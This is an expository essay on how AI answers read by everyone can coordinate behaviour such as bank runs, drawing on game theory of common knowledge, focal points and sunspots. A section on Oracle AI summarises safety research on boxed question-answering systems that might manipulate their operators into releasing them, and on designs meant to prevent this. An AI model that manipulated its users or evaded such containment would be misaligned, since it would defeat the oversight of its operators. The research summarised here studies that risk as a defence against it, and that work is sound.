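# Broadcast AI answers as focal points: common knowledge and coordinated behaviour

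## The same answer read in private and read by everyone

If an AI system says "this bank may not survive the week" in answer to a question, the effect depends on how many people read the answer and what they know about one another. Three operators who read it on a closed terminal learn something about the bank. If every depositor reads it and knows that the others are reading it too, each also learns something about what the others are likely to do that afternoon. A *private answer* is one whose reader has no reason to think that others have read it. A *broadcast answer* reaches a large public in the same form, and its readers know that others receive it.

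The difference matters wherever people must guess what others will do, and philosophers and economists studied it long before chatbots existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1740 that people can coordinate only if they all know what behaviour to expect from one another. It credits the first full philosophical analysis to David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Bank runs are a standard application in economics.

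### A bank with 100 depositors

Suppose a bank has 100 depositors with equal deposits and fails if 70 or more of them withdraw. Each depositor decides once whether to stay or withdraw, without seeing what the others do. The payoff for withdrawing is 0. The payoff for staying is 10 if the bank survives and −15 if it fails.

If all 100 depositors stay, each gets 10, and anyone who left alone would get 0. If all 100 leave, each gets 0, and anyone who stayed alone would get −15. Both outcomes are therefore *equilibria*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their choice. A split is not an equilibrium. If 30 leave, the bank survives and each of the 30 would have done better to stay. If 85 leave, each of the 15 who stayed would have done better to leave. Game theorists call this a *coordination game*. It has several equilibria, and each person does best by matching what the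 others choose.

The example is similar to the model that Diamond and Dybvig published in 1983, but simpler. As *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) summarises that model, deposits that people can withdraw on demand insure them against a sudden need for cash, but also create a coordination problem in which a run is one of the equilibria. The 100-depositor bank has the same problem, and its assets are identical whether or not depositors run.

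Most depositors won't be sure whether the bank will fail, so they have to judge how likely it is. If the chance of failure is *p*, staying pays 10(1 − *p*) − 15*p* = 10 − 25*p* on average, and leaving pays 0. A depositor should therefore leave when *p* exceeds 10/25, or 40%.

In this example *p* is entirely a belief about other people. Take a depositor who thinks that each of the other 99 will leave with probability 50%, independently of the rest. The chance that 70 or more of them go is less than one in 10,000. Raise the 50% to 80% and the chance of failure is about 99%. The tipping point lies at roughly 69%, where *p* is 40% and the depositor is indifferent. (If all 100 leave at random with exactly that probability, this is technically a third equilibrium, but a small shift in expectations either way is enough to make everyone prefer staying or everyone prefer leaving.)

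Suppose the three operators also keep their money at this bank, and the warning frightens them into withdrawing it. Three withdrawals are 67 too few to make the bank fail. Each operator gives up 10, and nothing else changes.

In the broadcast case, every depositor reads the same sentence. A depositor who used to think that half of the others might leave must now estimate how many will leave when all of them have read the warning and are making the same estimate. If the estimate rises to four in five, *p* goes from almost zero to 99%, and leaving is the only sensible choice. When all 100 depositors reason this way, the bank fails, and the warning has helped cause what it warned about.

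The warning need not cause a run. "All stay" is still an equilibrium, because depositors who expect one another to ignore the warning will be right to ignore it. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026) reaches a similar result in a richer model, where all depositors see the same noisy signal of the bank's condition. If the signal is bad enough, a run is the only equilibrium. Over a middle range of signals, a run and no run are both equilibria, and which one occurs may depend on which stands out to people as what others will do (a *focal point*). In that model, a bad signal that later turns out to be wrong can cause a run on a strong bank.

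### What the depositors know about one another

An intermediate case between three readers and a full broadcast shows that the number of readers isn't all that matters. In this case, all 100 depositors read the warning, but each reads it alone and supposes that nobody else has seen it. The warning is *mutual knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it but doesn't necessarily know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that only she knows. When one student says it aloud, it becomes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

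The endless chain matters in the bank example because no finite part of it is enough to make Anna leave. Suppose that a depositor who knows of no warning always stays, and that nobody finds the warning alarming enough to leave on its content alone. If Anna reads it and thinks she is the only reader, she expects the other 99 to stay, so she stays. Now suppose she knows that all the others have read it, but thinks each of them believes himself to be the only reader. She expects each of them to stay for the same reason, so she stays again. Adding any finite number of layers of "she knows that they know" gives the same result, because the reasoning still ends at an imagined depositor who believes he is the only reader and stays. Common knowledge rules out this imagined depositor. Only then can Anna consistently expect everyone to leave because everyone expects everyone to leave.

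Anna's decision at each step depends on a *higher-order belief*, a belief about what other people believe, or about what they believe others believe. Real depositors are rarely certain of such things, so theorists also use a weaker condition, common *p*-belief, which replaces each "knows" with "believes with probability at least *p*". This *p* is a degree of belief, separate from the chance of failure above.

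Nobody can think an infinite chain of thoughts, but De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) argue in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that people do not have to, because they infer the whole chain from the fact that an event was public. In one of their two studies, 57 people watched animations of two library guards witnessing a coffee spill. The guards were in plain view of each other in the public version and hidden from each other by bookshelves in the private one. The researchers then presented a sentence with 18 layers of "knows that", which no one could follow, and asked whether a guard would be justified in believing it however long it grew. In the public version 89.5% agreed that he would, compared with 17.5% in the private version, where the correct figure was zero. This suggests that people track the distinction well but sometimes see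 common knowledge where there is none.

People also act differently when knowledge is common rather than merely shared. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, had participants decide whether to attempt a risky joint venture with a partner, and varied only how the two learned the payoffs. More people took the risk when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs than when a messenger informed both partners or when each found out separately. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a scenario in which the partner was a butcher and the venture was hot dogs. About 10% joined in with private knowledge, just under half when the knowledge was shared but not common, and about 90% when it was common. These pairs stood to gain from acting together, which is a friendlier setting than a bank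 run, but people reason about each other in the same way in both.

### Information and coordination

An answer can change a depositor's mind about the bank, the other readers, or both. The *information effect* is the change in behaviour caused by the answer's information about the world. The *coordination effect* is the change caused by what the answer implies about other readers' behaviour. We can vary the two effects separately with the 100 depositors. The table shows the chance of failure as it appears to one depositor who is considering staying.

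| Her belief about each of the other 99 | Bank fails at 70 withdrawals | Bank fails at 50 withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves with probability 50% | under 0.01% | 50% |
| Leaves with probability 80% | about 99% | almost 100% |

She starts at the top left, where she keeps her money in the bank. Suppose a private answer now reveals that the bank has lost cash, so that 50 withdrawals would be enough to finish it. Her opinion of the other depositors is unchanged, but the chance of failure is now 50%, above her limit of 40%, so she leaves. This is a pure information effect. If all 100 depositors received this answer privately and reasoned as she does, they would all leave, so a run by itself does not prove that they coordinated. Suppose instead that the bank is as strong as before, and a broadcast answer only raises her estimate of the others' leaving from 50% to 80%. She moves down the left-hand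 column and again leaves, although she has learned nothing about the bank.

Actual warnings tend both to inform people and to show them that others have received the same information. *Public Information and Coordination* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2009) mentions the run on the American bank IndyMac in June 2008, which came immediately after the public release of letters from Senator Charles Schumer about the bank's health. Depositors may well have learned something about IndyMac from the letters, but they could also see that other depositors were reading them. The timing of the run does not show how much each effect contributed.

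A public announcement can change what people do even when it tells them nothing new, as a puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Two of the diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Everyone can see the others' faces but not their own, so they all already know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. Nobody moves at the first ring, but both messy diners reach for a napkin at the second.

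The cook told the diners something they already knew, yet they acted on it. Before the announcement, the first diner could not rule out that his own face was clean. If it was, the second diner saw only clean faces and did not know that anyone was messy. After the announcement, he knew that she knew someone was messy. So when she sat still at the first ring, he could conclude that she saw a messy face, which had to be his.

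Depositors can be in the same position as the diners. They may all know from the newspapers that 70 withdrawals would sink the bank, and may have wondered for months whether the others were worried. A broadcast answer that repeats the point can start a run even though it contains no new information about the bank's accounts.

In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) write that public information both conveys something about underlying conditions and serves as a focal point for the group's beliefs. They point to a literature on the extreme case, "sunspots", which are signals with no bearing on those conditions that coordinate people purely because everyone can see them. The term goes back to William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century and thought they really did affect an agricultural economy. Morris and Shin object to sunspot models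 because most public information does carry some news, so a realistic account has to handle both roles together.

Separating them in real data is hard, because it requires seeing how the same person reacts to the same fact when it is private and when it is public. Hertzberg and colleagues found something close to this in Argentina. Until 1998, the central bank generally shared credit records among lenders only for borrowers who owed more than $200,000 in total. In April 1998 it announced that it would share the records of nearly all borrowers, including ratings that banks had filed earlier that year believing they would stay confidential. The banks did not receive the data until about July. For roughly three months, a bank that had given a firm a poor rating knew that the firm's other lenders would soon see it, but had received no new information from the registry.

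The study compared firms just below the old threshold with firms just above it, whose records lenders were already sharing. During those three months the announcement reduced a firm's debt with the lenders that had rated it poorly by 15%. The same firms' debt with lenders that had rated them well fell sharply, but only later, when the bad ratings came out. The early reaction appeared only where a firm borrowed from several banks, as one would expect if each bank was worried about what the others would do. In the published version, *Public information and coordination*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) conclude that making the information public increased financial distress among firms.

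This is good evidence that people who learn nothing new will act because they expect others to act. It doesn't quite match the barbecue case, because the other lenders did have something to learn. The pessimistic banks were reacting to the effect they expected the new information to have on those lenders.

### Oracle AI and its operators

Writers on AI safety discussed question-answering machines well before chatbots were widely used, but they were worried about a different danger. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined "Oracle AI", an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. They were concerned that a system far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future, and that its goals might be flawed. Restricting such a system to answering questions seemed like a way to limit that power, but they found that even this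 approach presents considerable challenges.

In the oracle proposal, a few controlled operators put questions to a boxed machine, so the weak point is the conversation itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, warn that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through the content of their answers. They offer two designs meant to prevent an oracle from talking its users into releasing it. One chooses its answer as if it expected nobody to read it, and the other can transmit only limited information. Both designs restrain the machine, but neither is meant to address what one reader infers from the fact that another has seen the same answer.

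Later work on oracles pays more attention to answers that change the events they describe, but it mostly still assumes a small audience. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) has several AI predictors compete, but a single "principal" reads their predictions and picks an action. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, comes closer to the depositors' problem. In its example, a highly trusted oracle predicts that share prices will rise, people buy, and prices do rise. This oracle has many readers, but Rubi and Johannes ask how it picks among several forecasts that would each come true, not how the buyers come to expect one another to buy. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises doubt about whether an oracle could be "singular and isolated" at all.

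When only a few operators see the answer, the coordination effect is very small. The other 97 depositors do not know that the answer exists, so their behaviour cannot depend on it, and an operator can treat that behaviour as fixed. If the operators need to act together, they can talk to one another directly. A mistaken or manipulative answer can still do great harm by misleading the people who read it, but that harm comes from the information effect.

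The effect of telling only three people depends on who they are and what they do. Three operators who held 70 of the 100 deposits between them could make the bank fail on their own. Three officials whose reaction everyone could see would pass on the warning without repeating it. And if one of the three gives the sentence to a newspaper, the remaining depositors are in the broadcast case.

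## How a public answer selects one outcome among several

"All stay" and "all leave" are both equilibria at the 100-depositor bank, so something other than the payoffs has to lead the depositors to expect the same outcome. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) argued that people can often coordinate without speaking by looking for an option that stands out and that each can expect the others to notice. He called such an option a *focal point*.

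Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, to imagine that they had to meet someone in New York City. The two had not arranged a place or a time and could not communicate. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. New York has thousands of possible meeting places, so random guessing would almost never have worked. Grand Central's only advantage was that people from New Haven expected one another to think of it. The sample was small and, as Schelling admitted, unscientific.

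Later experiments separated what first comes to mind from what people expect of others. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) describes one by Judith Mehta and colleagues. When 88 people named any flower they liked, 35.2% said "rose". Another 90 people earned more if they named the same flower as an anonymous partner, and 66.7% of them said "rose". Many of them had evidently thought of another flower but said "rose" because they expected their partner to say it.

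An outsider can also supply the focal point. McAdams imagines two people who have lost each other in a town and who know that they both read the local newspaper. If that morning's front page has a story about one of three possible meeting places, both have a reason to go there, even though the journalist didn't mean to help them. He also cites an experiment with three possible outcomes, none better than the others for both players. A suggestion from the experimenters raised coordination from 40% to 98%.

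### From reading the answer to acting on it

A broadcast answer can coordinate depositors the way the newspaper coordinates the lost pair. A depositor who notices the answer expects the others to have noticed it and to act on it, which makes acting on it her best choice too.

Suppose Anna reads the warning "Depositors should take their money out of this bank today." She thinks that each of the other 99 depositors has a 90% chance of having read it, and that anyone who has read it has a 90% chance of acting on it. Those who missed it will stay. Each of the others therefore has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of leaving, and the chance that at least 70 of them leave is over 99%. Staying would cost her almost 15 on average, so she leaves.

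If both figures are 80% instead, each of the others leaves with probability 64%. The bank then has about a 10% chance of failing, so staying is worth about 7.5 on average, and Anna stays. A warning can therefore fail to cause a run even if most depositors read it and most readers would act on it.

The hardest step to justify is the expectation that readers will act. Every reader is in Anna's position, trying to work out what the others will do. Since a run and no run are both equilibria, readers can't tell by logic alone whether the others will act on the answer. Schelling thought people settle such questions with imagination as much as with logic, using whatever clue they can all see.

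At a calm bank, a warning also has to compete with an existing focal point, which is to stay, because everyone stayed yesterday. One of Schelling's puzzles suggests how strong the status quo can be. One player had a sheet marked with an "X" and the other had a blank sheet. Each could leave the sheet alone or change it, and they won only if exactly one sheet had an "X" at the end. The player with the "X" would then get $3 and the other $2. Of the 22 people who started with the "X", 18 kept it, and 14 of the 19 with blank sheets left them blank, although that meant accepting the smaller prize.

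A reassurance works through the same steps in the other direction. Suppose rumours have led Anna to think that each of the others will leave with probability 75%. The bank then has about an 86% chance of failing, and she is about to withdraw. She then reads a broadcast answer: "Depositors are keeping their money in this bank." If she thinks it will persuade just one in ten of the likely leavers to stay, her estimate for each of the others falls to 67.5%, just under the tipping point of 69%. The chance of failure drops below 30%, and she stays. The other depositors can reason in the same way, which gives her reason to lower her estimate further.

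The reassurance succeeds so easily because expectations were already close to the tipping point. If the rumours had pushed Anna's estimate to 95%, it would have had to change the minds of more than a quarter of the likely leavers. A reassurance does have one lasting advantage in that it points to the outcome that is better for everyone.

### What can break the chain

A public answer can select an outcome only if that outcome is an equilibrium. Suppose the answer recommends that the roughly 30 depositors whose account numbers end in 0, 1 or 2 withdraw. If they all obeyed, the bank would survive, and each of them would have given up 10 for nothing. Anyone who sees this will stay. A warning to everybody would also not work if depositors who stayed received their 10 even after the bank had failed. No one would then gain by withdrawing, so everyone staying would be the only equilibrium.

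Readers also have to interpret the answer in the same way. If an AI system reports "unusual activity" at the bank, half the depositors may take this as a reason to withdraw and the other half as a reason to wait. With around 50 withdrawals, the bank survives. Reassurances are especially prone to this problem. "There is no need to withdraw" may calm a depositor who has heard the rumours, but it may alarm one who hasn't, because it suggests that others are worried.

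Finally, a public answer can select one outcome only if no rival answer is equally prominent. Schelling gave people a map and asked where they would go to meet a partner who had the same map. When the map showed one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and would all have met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. McAdams similarly argues that when three systems of measurement each have many public endorsements, one more is unlikely to change anyone's expectations unless it comes from a different kind of source. He thinks this partly explains why laws can coordinate people even without the threat of punishment, since the state may be the only public body to address the question.

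Two contradictory AI answers about the bank can still lead to a run. Suppose Anna thinks that half of the other depositors will follow the warning and half the reassurance. She can safely leave her money in if it takes 70 withdrawals to make the bank fail, but not if 50 are enough.

### Signals with no content

None of these conditions requires the answer to be true, or even to be about the bank. Suppose a screen in the town square lights up red or blue at random, and the depositors expect one another to withdraw on red and stay on blue. No depositor gains by ignoring the screen while the others follow it. Economists call the random signal a sunspot and this outcome a *sunspot equilibrium*. Each depositor gets 5 on average, half of what each would get if they all ignored the screen and stayed.

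A sunspot equilibrium of this kind is a simple case of a *correlated equilibrium*, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A random device recommends an action to each player. The recommendations form a correlated equilibrium if every player does best by following his own when the others follow theirs, given what his implies about theirs.

A random signal can also make people better off. In the game Hawk/Dove, two people want the same thing, and each can insist on having it (Hawk) or give way (Dove). The table shows one version, with the first player's payoff before the second's.

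| | Second player: Dove | Second player: Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **First player: Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **First player: Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

The game has two equilibria in which the players make definite choices, and in both, one plays Hawk and the other plays Dove. The players disagree about which equilibrium is better. If they have no way to choose between the two, they may each play Hawk half the time, which gives each an average of 0.5. If they use a coin toss that both can see to decide who plays Hawk, they never clash, and each averages 1. The loser of the toss gets nothing, but he would lose 1 by playing Hawk against a Hawk, so he has no reason to play Hawk anyway.

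Private recommendations can do better still. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, go through one of Aumann's examples. Both players get 6 if they both give way and 0 if they both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. A device picks one of three recommendations with equal probability: both give way, only the first player insists, or only the second insists. Each player sees only his own part of the recommendation. Each also has a third option, which the device never recommends.

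A player told to insist knows that the other has been told to give way, so he obeys and gets 7 instead of 6. If he is told to give way, the other is equally likely to have been told either. He then gets 4 on average by giving way and 3.5 by insisting, so he obeys again. Each player averages 5, compared with about 4.67 in the best equilibrium they could reach without the device.

A broadcast answer cannot produce this result because its readers all see the whole recommendation, so it can only direct them to an outcome that is already an equilibrium. Private recommendations can also fail. In another game that Forges and Ray discuss, each player would average 4 if both followed the device, compared with 3 in the only equilibrium. But the advice fails because a player who would get 2 by following his recommendation can get 4 by disobeying it.

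### Experiments with arbitrary and interested messages

Forges and Ray report that most people in laboratory experiments follow a mediator's recommendations, though it is hard to tell why. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tried to find out how little a message needs to have an effect. They recruited 103 undergraduates. Eight acted as "leaders", and the rest played Hawk/Dove for the payoffs in the table above, paid in dollars. Each session had about nine rounds, and players faced a new anonymous opponent in each round.

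One group played without any message. In another, the experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round, and it pointed to one of the two Hawk/Dove combinations. In the remaining two groups, a leader wrote a recommendation on the blackboard. A lottery picked the leaders in one group and a political quiz picked them in the other, but the experimenters had secretly supplied the messages. All players who saw a message knew they could ignore it.

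Without a message, 51% of choices happened to match the recommendation that the other groups saw. The figure rose to 65% with the spinner, 74% with the lottery leader and 76% with the quiz leader, all statistically significant increases. The quiz leader had a significantly larger effect than the spinner, but the lottery leader did not. In the version published in 2005, McAdams and Nadler describe the spinner result as the most striking. The players could see that the spinner was random and had no authority, yet it influenced them about as strongly when it pointed them towards Dove, the losing role, as when it pointed them towards Hawk.

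The effect of the spinner was moderate. If two players each follow it 65% of the time, independently, both follow it in only about 42% of pairs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the players reasoned about what their opponents would do or the spinner simply drew their attention to one option. McAdams and Nadler think the first explanation is more likely. Comparing a public message with no message cannot settle the question, which is why experiments that vary how public a message is are so useful.

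Sunspots affect markets too. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) report what they describe as the first direct evidence of sunspot equilibria. Their laboratory market had a low-price and a high-price equilibrium, and participants saw a random signal unrelated to the value of what they were trading. In a "call market", where traders submitted bids and offers without seeing anyone else's and all trades took place at a single price, participants always coordinated on the signal. In a "double auction", where they could watch bids and offers come in, they did so only occasionally.

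Coordination could also break down when it was unclear which action went with which signal, as Duffy (2006) notes in a later survey, *Experimental Macroeconomics*. The double auction result suggests that traders need an arbitrary signal less when they can see what others are doing. Depositors who can see whether there is a queue outside the bank may likewise need a broadcast answer less. Even without such evidence, groups do not always adopt the signal. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2018) found that some groups in a simulated economy coordinated on random announcements, while others appeared to settle permanently at a high or low level of output.

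A bank warning faces an added difficulty because it points to the worse of two equilibria. Kuang, Weber and Dana tested such advice in *How effective is advice from interested parties?* (2007). Two players each chose *a*, *b* or *c* and earned points only if their choices matched: 6 each for *a*, 5 for *b* and 4 for *c*. Without advice, all 20 participants chose *a*. When the experimenter advised both players to choose *b*, 9 of 18 did, although they would have been better off if both had ignored the advice.

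The 100-depositor bank would survive comfortably if the same share of depositors obeyed a warning, but this comparison probably understates the danger. In the experiment, a player who followed the advice alone got nothing and missed out on 6 points. A depositor who leaves alone misses out on 10 but avoids the risk of losing 15, so caution gives depositors an additional reason to obey a warning.

Kuang and colleagues then added a third person, who made no choice but earned 5 points if both players chose *b*. Even without advice, 61% of players now chose *b*, apparently out of concern for the third person. The share barely changed, to 63%, when that person recommended *b*, but it was 81% when a neutral outsider made the same recommendation. Both players in a pair chose *b* in 31% of cases when the third person gave the advice and in 75% when the outsider did.

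The groups were small, with 18 to 32 players each, and the difference between the two kinds of advice only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. The instructions also told players that anyone who expected the other player to follow the advice could earn points only by following it too, which depositors would have to work out for themselves. Still, the result is surprising for a pure theory of focal points, because interested advice is just as visible to both players as neutral advice. A likely explanation is that players expected one another to discount interested advice.

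The same could happen to an AI system's warning about a bank if the system's developer was known to sell a competing savings account. Anna might believe the warning and still leave her money in the bank, because she expects the other depositors to distrust the warning.

A source's past influence can also increase its future influence. McAdams argues that officials whose announcements are prominent enough to change behaviour will seem good at predicting it, when they are actually causing it. People then have more reason to pay attention to the next announcement. An AI system whose broadcast answers had twice set off bank runs would have an impressive record of forecasting them, and depositors would have good reason to expect one another to act on its next warning.

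### Where people gain by differing

Depositors want to match one another, but in other situations people do better by acting differently from the rest. In those situations, a recommendation made to everyone becomes bad advice if everyone follows it. Suppose 100 drivers choose between a highway and a back road. The back road always takes 40 minutes, and the highway takes 10 minutes plus half a minute for every car on it. If 60 drivers take the highway, both routes take 40 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

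Now suppose a broadcast answer recommends the highway to all 100 drivers. If they all follow it, the trip takes 60 minutes, so a driver who expects this will take the back road and save 20 minutes. If the answer recommends the back road instead, a driver who expects the others to follow it can take the empty highway and arrive in 10.5 minutes. In both cases the drivers notice the answer and expect others to act on it, but each driver's best response is to do the opposite. A driver has more reason to ignore the advice when she is more confident that the others will follow it.

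The problem comes from giving everyone the same recommendation, and a public rule can avoid it by sending drivers on different routes. For example, cars with number plates ending in 0 to 5 could take the highway and the rest the back road. If each final digit is equally common, about 60 drivers take the highway and nobody has a reason to disobey. The spinner in the Hawk/Dove experiment also worked by giving the two players opposite roles. If it had pointed to Hawk for both, each player who expected the other to obey would have done better to play Dove.

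## How widely shared the knowledge must be

Anna can never be certain that all the other depositors have read a broadcast answer, because some may have been asleep or stopped at the first line. Strict common knowledge is therefore rare, yet people coordinate all the time, so something weaker must often be enough. How much weaker it can be depends on how the news spreads and on what a reader stands to lose by acting alone.

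### The electronic mail game

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that people can fail to coordinate even when what they know is very close to common knowledge. His "electronic mail game" resembles an older puzzle about two generals, and Morris and Shin (1996) explain it in that form in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills to the north and south of an enemy. They win only if the enemy is unprepared and both divisions attack.

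Only the northern general knows whether the enemy is ready. If it isn't, he sends a messenger to the southern general, who sends back a confirmation. The northern general confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger gets lost. In Rubinstein's version, two computers exchange these messages automatically.

Suppose the enemy is ready with probability 10%, and each messenger has a 1% chance of getting lost. A general gets a payoff of 1 from a successful attack, −10 from a failed one and 0 from staying in camp. Even if he knows the enemy is unprepared, he should attack only if he is at least 91% sure that the other general will attack too. When the enemy is unprepared, an average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost. Each general then knows that the enemy is unprepared, knows that the other knows it, and so on through dozens of layers, but neither ever attacks.

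The explanation starts with a southern general who has received no message. Either the enemy is ready, which has a probability of 10%, or the enemy is unprepared and the messenger got lost, which has a probability of 0.9%. He concludes that the enemy is almost certainly ready, so he stays in camp.

A northern general who has sent his message and received no reply knows that either his messenger or the southern general's got lost. The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, because the reply could only go missing if the original message had arrived. He therefore thinks it more likely than not that the southern general has heard nothing and is staying in camp, so he stays too. A southern general who has confirmed the message but heard nothing more faces the same odds. It is more likely than not that his confirmation got lost, in which case the northern general is staying, so he stays as well.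 The same argument applies however many messages get through, because the last one always goes unanswered.

The generals fail to coordinate partly because the messengers are unreliable and partly because each general, like a depositor, decides for himself. If they could be trusted to follow orders, the northern general could be told to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the southern general to attack if he has received at least one message. They would then attack together 89.1% of the time, and the northern general would attack alone only 0.9% of the time. But Morris and Shin point out that a northern general who decides for himself will be tempted to hold back when he gets no reply. The southern general can anticipate this, so the plan fails.

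### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed a measure of how close a group is to common knowledge. An event is *common p-belief* if everyone gives it a probability of at least *p*, everyone gives a probability of at least *p* to everyone doing so, and so on. According to Morris and Shin, if people can coordinate when they have common knowledge of the game they are playing, they can also coordinate approximately when they have common *p*-belief with *p* close enough to 1. They also report that common *p*-belief is necessary for this kind of coordination.

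The chain is endless, so it can't be checked one layer at a time. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) credits Monderer and Samet with a shortcut. An event is called *p-evident* if, whenever it happens, everyone gives probability at least *p* to its having happened. Because everyone does so whenever the event happens, everyone also gives probability at least *p* to the claim that everyone does so. The remaining layers follow in the same way.

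Whenever the first message arrives, the southern general is certain that it has, and the northern general gives its arrival a probability of at least 49.75%. From that moment, the enemy's lack of preparation is common *p*-belief for any *p* up to 49.75%. Further confirmations add layers of knowledge but never raise this figure, because whoever sent the last message still thinks that message was slightly more likely than not to have been lost. An attack that requires 91% confidence is therefore impossible, but one that requires only 40% could go ahead.

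### Why a warning needs less

Warnings and reassurances differ in the same way at the 100-depositor bank. A depositor does best to leave once they see a 40% chance that the bank will fail, and to stay only if they are at least 60% confident that it will survive.

Suppose an AI system's answer about the bank has gone either to all 100 depositors or to just one, and a reader can't tell which. Anna reads it and considers the two possibilities equally likely. (This would be reasonable even if private answers were 100 times as common as broadcast ones, because each broadcast has 100 readers.) If the answer did go to everyone, every depositor thinks there is a 50% chance that it did, so it is common 50%-belief that everyone has read the answer.

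In the first case, the bank is calm and depositors who haven't read the warning will stay. If Anna expects readers to leave, she sees a 50% chance that all the others are leaving and the bank will fail. This is above her limit of 40%, so she leaves. The other readers can reason the same way, so a run is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the warning.

Suppose the bank is in a panic and the answer is a reassurance. Depositors who haven't read it will withdraw. Even if Anna expects every reader to stay, she sees a 50% chance that she is the only reader and that the other 99 depositors will withdraw. She would need to be 60% confident that the bank will survive to stay, so she withdraws too. All 100 depositors will withdraw even if all of them have read the reassurance. In a milder panic, in which many non-readers would stay anyway, the reassurance could work even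 if depositors were less confident that others had read it.

This asymmetry depends on the payoffs. If a depositor lost 5 instead of 15 by staying at a failing bank, she would leave only when she thought the chance of failure exceeded 67%, so she would stay if she were 33% confident that the bank would survive. A reassurance would then need less shared belief than a warning.

For two people, 50% is an important dividing line. Morris uses a result he obtained with Atsushi Kajii. Suppose the probability that both people have read an answer is *P*. For any *p* below one half, the probability that this is common *p*-belief is at least

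1 − (1 − *P*)(1 − *p*)/(1 − 2*p*).

If *P* is 99% and *p* is 40%, the result is 97%. So if two people have almost certainly both read a warning, they almost certainly have the level of shared belief they need in order to leave. There is no such guarantee when *p* is 60%. Morris gives an example, structured much like the generals' messages, in which an event is almost certain to occur but is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more.

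The formula does not carry over directly to 100 depositors, because it is much less likely that all of them have read the answer. If each depositor reads it with probability 99%, independently of the others, the chance that all of Anna's 99 fellow depositors have read it is only 37%. But a run needs only 70 withdrawals, and at least 70 of the others have almost certainly read the answer. Anna's decision therefore depends on whether enough of them have read it and will act on it.

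### One source or a chain of messages

The generals' difficulty also comes from passing the news back and forth. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes the game so that a mediator informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate on the better but riskier action even though their knowledge is at most mutual, as long as the chance of a message failing is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

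A broadcast answer is more like the mediator than like the messengers. Suppose two large depositors could each make the bank collapse by withdrawing, and face the same payoffs as Anna. In a panic, a mediator sends both of them a reassurance, and each message independently has a 1% chance of failing. A depositor who receives it is 99% sure that the other has received it too, so both can safely stay. The reassurance could still work if each message had up to a 40% chance of failing. If the mediator told only one of them, and the two then exchanged confirmations as the generals do, neither would be more than 49.75% sure that his own last message had arrived, and both would withdraw.

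News can also spread through many small gatherings. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) found that coordination can still fail in the same way when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once. A reassurance that spreads through dozens of separate group chats may be public within each chat and still not give depositors enough confidence in the people outside it.

The number of options also affects how widely shared the knowledge must be. Morris and Shin consider people who each choose from a continuous range of actions and want to be as close as possible to everyone else, where some shared choices are better for the group than others. If the best choice is common knowledge, they can always settle on it. But if they have only common *p*-belief, even for *p* very close to 1, the only equilibrium is for everyone to take one fixed action whatever the circumstances. Depositors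 have an easier problem because they only choose between staying and leaving.

### Advice on paper and advice read aloud

The theory assumes that people reason correctly through many layers of belief. Experiments can test whether they behave as if they do, and most have used the *minimum-effort game*. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and everyone's pay depends on the lowest number in the group. In the version that Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) used in *You Better Play 7*, a player earned

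6 + lowest number − (own number − lowest number).

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets 13. If everyone chooses 1, each gets 7. A player who chooses 7 when someone else chooses 1 gets only 1. Any number is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it, but the high numbers are risky. Advice to choose 7 is more like a reassurance than a warning, because everyone does better if the whole group follows it, but a player who follows it alone does badly.

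*Talking Ourselves to Efficiency* (Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher, 2009) reports the closest laboratory test of broadcasting. Groups of eight played a minimum-effort game and left advice for the next group. In one condition, players received advice privately. In another, all players received identical sheets with the previous group's advice and knew the sheets were identical. In a third, they also heard the advice read aloud.

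Only the groups that heard the advice read aloud reached the best outcome. Groups that received it only on identical sheets ended up at the worst one, according to Devetag and colleagues' summary of the study. Much of the advice was not encouraging, since many players told their successors to play safe.

If everyone knows that everyone has the same sheet, its contents are already close to common knowledge. In principle, that should have been enough, but Devetag and colleagues note that players may doubt whether the others have read their sheets or paid attention to them.

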